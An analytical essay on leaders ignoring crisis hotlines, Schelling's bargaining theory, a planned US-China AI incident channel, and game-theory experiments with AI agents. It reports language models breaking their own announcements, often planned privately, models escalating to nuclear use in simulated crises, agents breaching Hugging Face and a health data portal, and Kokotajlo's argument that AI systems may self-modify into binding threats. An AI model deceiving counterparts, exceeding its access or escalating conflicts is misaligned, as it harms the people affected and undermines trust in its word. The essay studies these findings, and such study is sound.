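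The evidence from 1999 rules out less. Jiang's conversation with Yeltsin makes it unlikely that he was hiding or that his telephones were out of order, but it doesn't show that he was ready to speak to Clinton. A friendly chat with Yeltsin committed Jiang to very little, whereas Clinton would have expected a response to his explanation, and Jiang may have needed his colleagues' agreement before giving one. Minutes of the leadership's meetings would help most, because they would show when it settled on a position. If it did so on the first day and Jiang still refused to speak to Clinton, slowness in deciding would not explain the delay. It would also help to know whether Chinese diplomats accepted the message that Jiang would not hear. A government that only needed time could let its diplomats listen, so a refusal from them too would suggest that the silence was meant as punishment.

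China's behaviour in February 1969 looks more like punishment. After a Chinese diplomat in the Netherlands defected to the United States, China cancelled a meeting between the Chinese and American ambassadors in Warsaw a few days before it was due. But China had already become less keen on the talks after Nixon ruled out any immediate change in American policy, so even here anger was probably not the only reason.

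Nobody has shown that any of these leaders refused a call for fear of being located. Such a fear would be reasonable in a war, and Schelling had a related worry that foreign observers might help an enemy find a country's missiles or learn when they were out of action. Zhou's report gives a different reason for the Chinese refusal, although the repeated Soviet requests for Mao's telephone number might have aroused that fear.

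These cases also can't show how often leaders ignore calls, or how often doing so gives them an advantage, because people are more likely to remember the calls that went unanswered in a crisis than the ones that got through.

### What a hotline changes

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It carried typed messages instead of voices, which gave each side time to translate and think. Kosygin used it in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its neighbours. Less than two years later, the operator in Beijing hung up on him.

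Schelling had made a similar argument in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), an article about the fear that an accident might start a nuclear war. His main point was that a false alarm or a stray missile leads to war only if somebody then decides to attack. People are tempted to attack because they believe that whoever strikes first will suffer much less. Each side therefore has to fear both the other's attack and the other's fear of being attacked. Schelling thought that a government might calm its enemy by saying that there had been an accident, asking the enemy to sit still for the moment, and making clear that it understood the event was an accident.

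A leader who does not answer a call in a crisis can give the caller a reason to attack. Suppose that a government would lose 60 by starting a war and 100 by being attacked first. It does better to attack if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to attack is above 60%. It puts the chance at 50% and calls the rival. It believes that a rival planning an attack would ignore the call nine times in ten, and that a rival with no such plan would ignore it five times in ten, out of anger or confusion. If nobody answers, its estimate rises to 64% and it does better to attack. If somebody answers, its estimate falls to 17%.

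In Chicken, a driver who becomes more afraid of a crash is more likely to yield, so a silent opponent can benefit from her fear. In this situation, the frightened side shoots instead of yielding. A leader who goes quiet to gain an advantage therefore has to know which situation the caller believes she is in, but his silence makes that difficult to find out.

Schelling's preferred remedy was to build forces that could survive a surprise attack. If the government would lose only 65 by being attacked first, it should wait unless the chance of attack is above 92%, and an unanswered call would not be enough to make it strike. Its rival, knowing that the government could wait, would also have less to fear. Schelling noted that this security might require more weapons, or more expensive ones, and so could conflict with the wish to disarm.

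After an alarm has passed, both sides may still be on alert, and neither wants to stand down first while the other can attack. Schelling thought the two sides should work out beforehand what timetable for standing down they could accept. He also thought a way to quickly negotiate a joint timetable could be extremely important once the alarm had passed, but the two sides can't negotiate one if either side's leaders won't answer.

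A hotline can't make anybody pick it up, and a side that gains by not hearing will leave it alone, as seems to have happened in 1999. We can use the standard payoffs to estimate when that is worthwhile. In an ordinary dispute, a leader whom custom favours loses 2 by being open to threats, since he gets −1 instead of +1. But suppose that accidents sometimes happen, and that whenever he misses the explanation there is an even chance of a crash, so that he loses 5 on average. Then it is worth keeping the line open if there are at least two accidents for every five disputes.

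If the loss from a crash were 1,000 instead of 10, a leader should keep the line open if there is even one accident for every 250 disputes. Nuclear powers therefore have a strong reason to answer, as long as they believe a missed call could end in war. Jiang could be fairly sure the United States wasn't about to attack China over the bombing of China's own embassy, so he risked little by ignoring Clinton.

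A hotline also makes silence easier to interpret. Before there was one, Deng's failure to answer Bush might have meant that the call never reached him. If both sides test the line regularly, the caller can rule out most technical faults, and a leader who ignores it has to expect her to take his silence as deliberate. If the line carries text, a duty officer will receive the message even if the leader doesn't want to talk, so the leader can delay his reply but can't easily convince anyone that he hasn't heard. This weakens a leader who was relying on ignorance, but helps one who only needed time to consult his colleagues.

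### A line for accidents with AI

A leader who kept a separate line for accidents could hear about them without exposing himself to threats. The United States and China have begun to plan a line of roughly this kind for artificial intelligence. At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November.

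By mid-November the channel was still being developed. In a speech that the Treasury released on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as one of several new links with China, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). It would let each side promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its models. Bessent gave no starting date and no details of how either side would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). On 17 November, two days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

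Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described incidents that the channel might handle. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Similar breaches have already happened elsewhere. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

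Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. A government can't warn another about an accident it hasn't heard of. In 1914 and 1969 the failure was inside one of the governments, but with AI it could easily be at a company that wants to investigate quietly before telling anyone.

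Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, who might work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They would also remove some of the reasons for silence in the earlier cases. An engineer can acknowledge a warning without taking a position on it for her government or waiting for its leaders to meet. A president can show anger by refusing to speak to his counterpart while the engineers keep exchanging warnings, though he could also order them to stop.

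Keeping threats off the line is harder, because an honest report of an AI accident can look much like the message from the driver whose brakes have failed. Suppose one government tells the other that an agent has escaped into its electricity network, that nobody can call it back, and that the only safe course is to shut down part of the network. The sender has lost control, and the receiver has the last clear chance. If shutting down does the receiver 1 unit of harm and an attack by the agent would do 10, the receiver should comply whenever it thinks the warning has more than a one in ten chance of being true. A government that wanted part of its rival's network off for a day could therefore send almost nine false warnings for every genuine one before the rival would do better to ignore them all.

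The receiver could protect itself by asking for proof, such as records of what the agent had done or details of the model, but those are what competing governments and companies most want to keep secret. Triolo said the channel might stay useful in times of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. A captain who sees the two red lights of a ship that can't steer can check the signal by watching the ship drift, but an escaped program is much harder to observe from outside.

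Sisson divided possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. A channel for reporting accidents helps most if the receiver can tell the two apart, but a government that had attacked on purpose would have good reason to call it an accident. Even so, a warning that the receiver only half believes may let it protect the hospital in time. It also makes it harder for the receiver to claim later that it did not know. Like the policeman who would rather not notice an offence, some officials might prefer not to receive a warning that they would then have to act on.

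When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as reported in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the meeting included the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted, so for now it depends on the memory and goodwill of the people who were there.

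The two presidents were on good terms in Shenzhen, although the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days earlier. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. They expected to meet again in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support, though he expected talking to help each side understand the risks. The first real test of the channel will come when one government is angry with the other. Clinton and Jiang also announced their hotline together at a summit, and it went unused less than two years later.

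## Artificial agents that cannot receive messages

If a computer program's designers gave it no means of receiving messages, nobody can threaten it, plead with it or warn it while it is running. By contrast, when Jiang did not take Clinton's call, American diplomats could still look for another way to reach him.

Suppose software drives both cars approaching the one-lane bridge, one red and one blue. Each car can commit itself to not yielding by deleting its instructions for yielding, and can broadcast that it has done so. Only the blue car can receive broadcasts. The red car is like Schelling's parachutist with the one-way radio, except that a machine's inability to receive messages may be easier to prove than a person's.

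### What a program gains and loses without a receiver

The parachutist's partner had to take his word that his receiver was dead, but the blue car's designers may be able to read the red car's code and see that no part of it handles messages. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed such a model, called program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code before they act. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that such schemes have trouble when nobody can inspect all of the code, or when somebody can change it afterward. Inspection would also reveal little about what a car run by a large neural network will do, because the network consists mostly of numbers set during training.

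A program with no instructions for yielding also can't have second thoughts, which Schelling expected the Soviet leaders to count on. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave humans less control. But the surveys tested how people judge an imaginary threat, and a government facing a real one would have more reason to look for the person who could switch the system off.

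The red car's owner is a weak point in the tactic. Most owners will want a private channel to their machine, so the blue car's owner can telephone her and argue that she should use it to stop the red car. If she has no such channel, she cannot order the red car to stop. She then unintentionally has the last clear chance, and has to block the bridge or warn the blue car.

The red car also misses offers. Suppose the blue car is taking a patient to hospital, so that crossing first is worth 9 to it instead of 1. If the red car could receive messages, the blue car could offer it 4 units to give way, leaving the red car with 3 instead of +1 and the blue car with 5 instead of −1. Without a receiver, the red car drives onto the bridge and both cars miss these gains.

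The most dangerous message for the red car to miss is that the blue car has already committed itself. How dangerous this is depends on who knows that the red car can't receive messages.

### Four cases on the bridge

Suppose both cars follow the same rule. When a car is ready, it yields if it has already received the other car's broadcast. Otherwise, it commits to going ahead and broadcasts that commitment. Each car is equally likely to be ready first. If both can hear, the one that is ready first crosses first, and each gets 0 on average. The table gives the results, with the standard payoffs, when one or both cars can't hear.

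| Which cars can't hear? | Does the other side know? | Red car's average | Blue car's average | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | Yes | +1 | −1 | None |
| Red only | No | −4.5 | −5.5 | 50% |
| Both | Yes | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1% |
| Both | No | −10 | −10 | 100% |

If the blue car's software has a record that the red car can't receive messages, the blue car drops the rule and yields, because the red car will commit itself whatever the blue car broadcasts. Without that record, the blue car commits itself whenever it is ready first. The red car doesn't receive the broadcast and commits itself too, so they crash. When the red car is ready first, the blue car receives its broadcast and yields.

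If neither car can receive messages and both sides know it, a broadcast has no effect. The cars are then playing the simultaneous game again, and the figures in the table assume that each keeps going one time in ten. If neither side knows this, each car commits itself and waits for the other to give way.

The rows marked "No" assume that a deaf car's own software doesn't register the fault either, which could happen if a receiver failed without setting off an alarm. If the red car's software does register the fault, the red car does better by yielding, for −1, than by committing itself, for an average of −4.5. If both receivers have failed and each car's software registers only its own fault, both cars yield and each gets 0.

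The red car could also broadcast that its receiver has failed. The blue car would then yield if its software put the chance that this was true above two in eleven, or about 18%, because committing itself would be worth less than −1 on average. The red car would therefore gain an advantage from a failed receiver or from a false report of one.

Now suppose that the two manufacturers decide beforehand whether to fit a receiver, and publish their decisions. If the blue car has one, the red car gets +1 without a receiver and 0 on average with one. If the blue car has none, the red car gets −0.1 without a receiver and −1 with one. The red car's manufacturer therefore does better to leave the receiver out in both cases, and so does the blue car's. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each manufacturer does better without a receiver whatever the other does, but both cars then get −0.1 instead of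 the average of 0 they would get if both had receivers.

The loss is small only because deaf cars are careful when each knows the other is deaf. If each kept going three times in ten, they would crash in 9% of encounters and their average payoff would be −0.9. The payoffs leave out the fact that neither car would hear about a closed road or an approaching ambulance.

### Committing before learning too much

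Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate, and will itself give in to a credible threat, however unfair, unless the effect on its reputation matters more. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does, so each wants to be first.

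An agent gives way only to commitments it has learned about, so by "first" Kokotajlo doesn't mean earlier by the clock. If the blue car commits on Monday and the red car commits on Tuesday without having found out, the blue car gains nothing by committing earlier. An agent therefore has a reason to avoid learning what others have done until it has committed itself, as the second players in Copenhagen had a reason not to look at the first player's demand.

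An agent without a receiver can still learn by reasoning that the other has committed. If the red car's software calculates that any sensible designer would already have committed the blue car, it will yield just as if it had heard a broadcast. To avoid this, it would have to stop analysing the blue car's likely behaviour and commit itself before working out what could go wrong. Kokotajlo accepts that agents would also have a motive to think longer, but he expects the pressure to be first to make them commit much sooner than would be best for them as a group.

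In his example, two AI systems think for a while about fairness and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, another well-known rule for dividing a gain. Because of this slight difference, they can't avoid a war when they meet many years later.

Suppose two machines have 100 units of electricity to share. The red machine can use all of it, but the blue one can use no more than 50. The Nash solution is the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible, which is 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each machine the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here that fraction is two thirds, so the red machine gets about 67 and the blue one about 33. If the red machine is committed to punishing anyone who leaves it less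 than 67, and the blue one anyone who leaves it less than 50, no division will satisfy both.

People seldom make brutal threats or carry out ruinous ones, but Kokotajlo argues that the same may not be true of machines, because people find it hard to bind themselves, while an AI system might only have to change its code. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she had been physically able to commit to it. He says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, although he added in 2020 that he thought they were among the most important things to think about.

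His argument applies best to agents that can prove their commitments to each other and won't meet again, since agents that deal with each other every day have reputations to protect. But he points out that in a repeated game, the side that commits first can still sometimes control the other.

### Commitments with conditions

A plain commitment to go on is dangerous because it does not depend on what the other side has done. A designer could instead make the commitment conditional. For example, the red car's published code might accept a coin toss with any car that also accepts one. If the other car has committed to going on, the red car yields nine times in ten and otherwise goes on.

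If the blue car's designer reads this code before she writes her own, she can expect 0 from accepting the toss. Committing the blue car to going on would give her +1 nine times in ten and −10 the tenth time, an average of −0.1, so she accepts the toss. The red car only needs to crash more than one time in eleven to deter her. A red car that always yielded to a commitment would do worse, because it would encourage every designer it met to make one.

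If the blue car commits anyway, the red car averages −1.9, worse than the −1 it would get by always yielding. The blue car's designers may also publish its code first. If that code is already fixed when the red car's designer starts writing, he does best to make the red car yield. Conditions alone can therefore move the race from the cars to their designers.

Another possibility is a compulsory waiting period. If commitments took effect only after an hour, two cars that had both committed themselves would find out in time. Each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so there must be a rule for clashes, for example that both commitments lapse and a coin toss decides. The delay would not help a deaf car, because it would not hear about the clash or the toss.

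Agents could also leave themselves room to revise a plan when they come across a possibility they had not considered when making it. The red machine in the electricity example might never have come across an honest opponent with a different idea of fairness. If both machines could revise their commitments, they might meet halfway, at about 58 units and 42. But a greedy opponent could then invent a theory of fairness to suit its demand. Schelling's escape hatch had the same drawback.

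All three remedies work only if information arrives before a commitment becomes final. A car with no receiver can benefit from them only if its designer finds out about the other car beforehand.

### Learners that stopped reacting

Adrian Hutter of Google tested whether programs could learn to force each other to yield. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021), first circulated in 2020, pairs of simple programs played Chicken and adjusted themselves after every round. Each program got 30 if both yielded and −30 if they crashed. If only one yielded, it got 0 and the other got 40. Because the crash was relatively mild, a program with these payoffs should yield only if the chance that the other will go on is above one in four, compared with one in ten on the bridge.

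The programs could see how their opponents made decisions. Each could therefore choose its move by predicting its opponent's, or choose independently. Hutter required them to choose independently at least one time in a thousand, because otherwise each would have to predict the other's predictions without end. He ran each pairing 100 times, for 1,000 adjustments.

Some programs treated the opponent as if it never changed. When two of these programs played each other, one ended up always going on and the other always yielding, and tiny differences at the start decided which did which. Other programs calculated how their own behaviour would change what the opponent learned. A setting controlled how much they expected the opponent to adjust. When a program with this setting at 3 met one with it at 1, the first could usually make the second yield. With SOS, one of the two learning methods, the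 program set at 1 averaged 0, the worst result short of a crash.

The SOS program that won did so by no longer acting on its predictions of the opponent, which Hutter compares to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. It was in effect deaf at the moment of choice, though it still used information about the opponent when it adjusted itself between rounds. This worked because its opponent could see the change and adapt to it.

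The same reasoning failed badly when both programs applied it with less accurate calculations. Hutter tried simplified versions of the learning methods, closer to those their inventors had proposed. When these programs predicted large adjustments from each other, both ended up going on, because each calculated that its opponent was about to yield.

Hutter also looked at the choice facing the programs' owners. A setting of 3 was about the best choice against every setting he tried, but if both owners used it, they averaged roughly 20 each, no better than with programs that ignored the opponent's learning. If both had yielded, they would have received 30 each. In a different game, the owners faced the same problem as the manufacturers with the receivers, because the more aggressive learning method was the better choice whatever the other owner chose, but both earned less when both chose it.

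These programs had only a few adjustable numbers and played a single game many times. The 2026 experiments use large language models, which can exchange messages in ordinary language and were trained on a great deal of text about Chicken.

### Announcements that models don't keep

If a car run by a language model announces that it will keep going and can't hear the reply, the other driver has to judge whether it will keep its word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often models do what they have publicly announced. They had nine models play six one-shot games in groups of three to five players. One of the games, the Volunteer's Dilemma, resembles Chicken for a group. Volunteers get 0 and the others get 1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone gets −5. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual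 choice.

The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Alibaba's small model Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models broke promises more often when doing so would help them without harming the group (72.9% of opportunities) than when it would help them but harm the group (38.4%). Another model graded the written reasoning behind 20,428 of the broken promises and rated most of it as showing little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

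The models had not made these promises themselves, and they were instructed to maximise their own result. A person in the same position might also feel free to ignore an announcement somebody else had written for her. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would break its own promise.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played in a group for ten rounds, again with six games. In each round the agents planned privately, made public announcements one after another, and then chose their actions after seeing every announcement. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tested in single-model and mixed groups. The researchers ran 20 trials in each of 126 conditions.

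| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |

The rates are for groups in which all five agents used the same model. In the Weakest Link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so an agent gains little by misleading the others. In the El Farol Bar game, people enjoy the bar only if fewer than half of them go, so an agent gains by persuading others to stay home, much as a driver gains by persuading another to yield. In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, their private plans already included more than 90% of the breaks.

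On the bridge, the blue car should still yield to a deaf opponent that keeps its word only 43.4% of the time, the average rate in the one-shot games, because a one in ten chance is enough to justify yielding. The blue car should keep going if the opponent keeps its word 3.3% of the time, as GPT-5.2 did in the Diner's Dilemma. Nobody has measured the rate on the bridge, and it varies too much between games for either figure to be a safe guess.

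In mixed groups, the models also differed in how they treated other agents' announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each person gains by ordering the expensive dish because the others share its cost, but everyone is better off if all five order the cheap one. A Llama agent grouped with four Claude agents averaged 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. With four GPT agents, it averaged 0.82, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Shi and colleagues concluded that Llama took announcements as promises and ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would, while GPT and Claude did not treat anyone's announcements as binding.

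If that is right, the Llama agent would have done better without hearing the announcements, provided that it then ordered the expensive dish, which earns at least 2 whatever the others do. But Llama may have preferred the cheap dish anyway. In groups of five Llama agents, nearly all ordered it almost every time, even though they had announced the expensive one. The Llama agent earned less when it announced last than when it announced first, but in both cases it had seen all the announcements before ordering. Running the experiment without sending the Llama agent any announcements would help to separate the two explanations.

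### Playing without messages

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) compares models with and without a channel for messages. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, without knowing how long the game would last, and the first attack ended it. An agent did best if it attacked while the other held back, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it held back and was attacked. Unlike in Chicken, an agent that expects an attack should therefore attack too, like the frightened government in the earlier example with a missed call.

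GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played four versions of the game 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages | 65% |
| Two agents that could send messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two agents told that there were ten periods | 100% |

Chupilkin concludes that communication helps agents signal their intentions and build trust, but the timing of the attacks suggests another explanation. Nearly all of them came in the first period, 51 of 52 without messages and 33 of 34 with them. According to the description of the game, each agent saw the other's messages only in later periods, so no agent had received one when it decided whether to attack in the first. The difference in the number of attacks must then come mostly from the agents' instructions, which told them that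 a channel existed. An agent told that it could explain itself later may have been more willing to wait.

If so, it matters whether an agent expects to be able to talk, and a rival known to be unreachable could provoke an attack before either side had anything to say. The effect also varied by model. The messages lowered the share of GPT-5 Mini's games that ended in an attack by 45 percentage points, while Sonnet never attacked in either version.

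Some agents used messages to reduce the danger of surprise attacks. In one game, a GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing it one round in advance, but such a promise can reassure only an opponent that receives it.

In Chupilkin's game, the experimenter removed the channel from both agents, so neither could choose whether to have one. There seems to be no published test in which a language model can close its own channel and its opponent finds out. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two versions of Chicken, one with a worse payoff for crashing, but the players choose simultaneously, and it tests one-way messages in a separate game. The Copenhagen experiment would be easy to repeat with models as the second players. A researcher could let them refuse to see the first player's demand, vary whether the first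 player learned of the refusal, and then do the same with Chicken.

Until somebody does this, the nearest evidence is how models behave in Chicken when neither side can send messages. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models against copies of themselves in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios written with the help of GPT-5.1, 379 of which have the structure of Chicken. On average, the models' choices gave the highest total payoff in 77% of the Chicken scenarios, compared with 61% across all the games. The Chicken figure was 92% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 36% for the small model Qwen3 8B. In Chicken, one side yielding often gives the same total as both yielding, so the score mainly reflects whether the models avoided a crash.

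A rival that could no longer yield could exploit a model this careful to avoid a crash, as pedestrians can exploit cars that always stop. The scenarios don't show whether the models would stay this careful with a rival that was plainly exploiting them, because each model chose only once and had no history with the other player.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In longer games, models have been much less willing to give way. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, each model publicly declared its intended action and privately chose its actual one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

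No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they said. These results count against leaving the last clear chance to a model of this kind.

But both models chose at the same time in every turn of the crises, because Payne wanted to preserve the uncertainty that real leaders face. Neither model could therefore watch the other make an irreversible move and then decide alone whether there would be a war, which is the situation the tactic relies on. A model that answers a threat with a bigger threat might still back down from an opponent that is unable to stop.

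Time pressure also changed the models' behaviour. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. GPT-5.2 seemed passive without a deadline, but under one it was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose. Six games are too few to measure this effect precisely, but they suggest that an opponent's behaviour early in a crisis may not predict what it will do at its last chance.

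Payne's simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model. The opponent saw the attack and had to decide whether to believe any explanation that followed. Schelling's idea of calming the enemy with an explanation could not work on a model that had stopped receiving messages.
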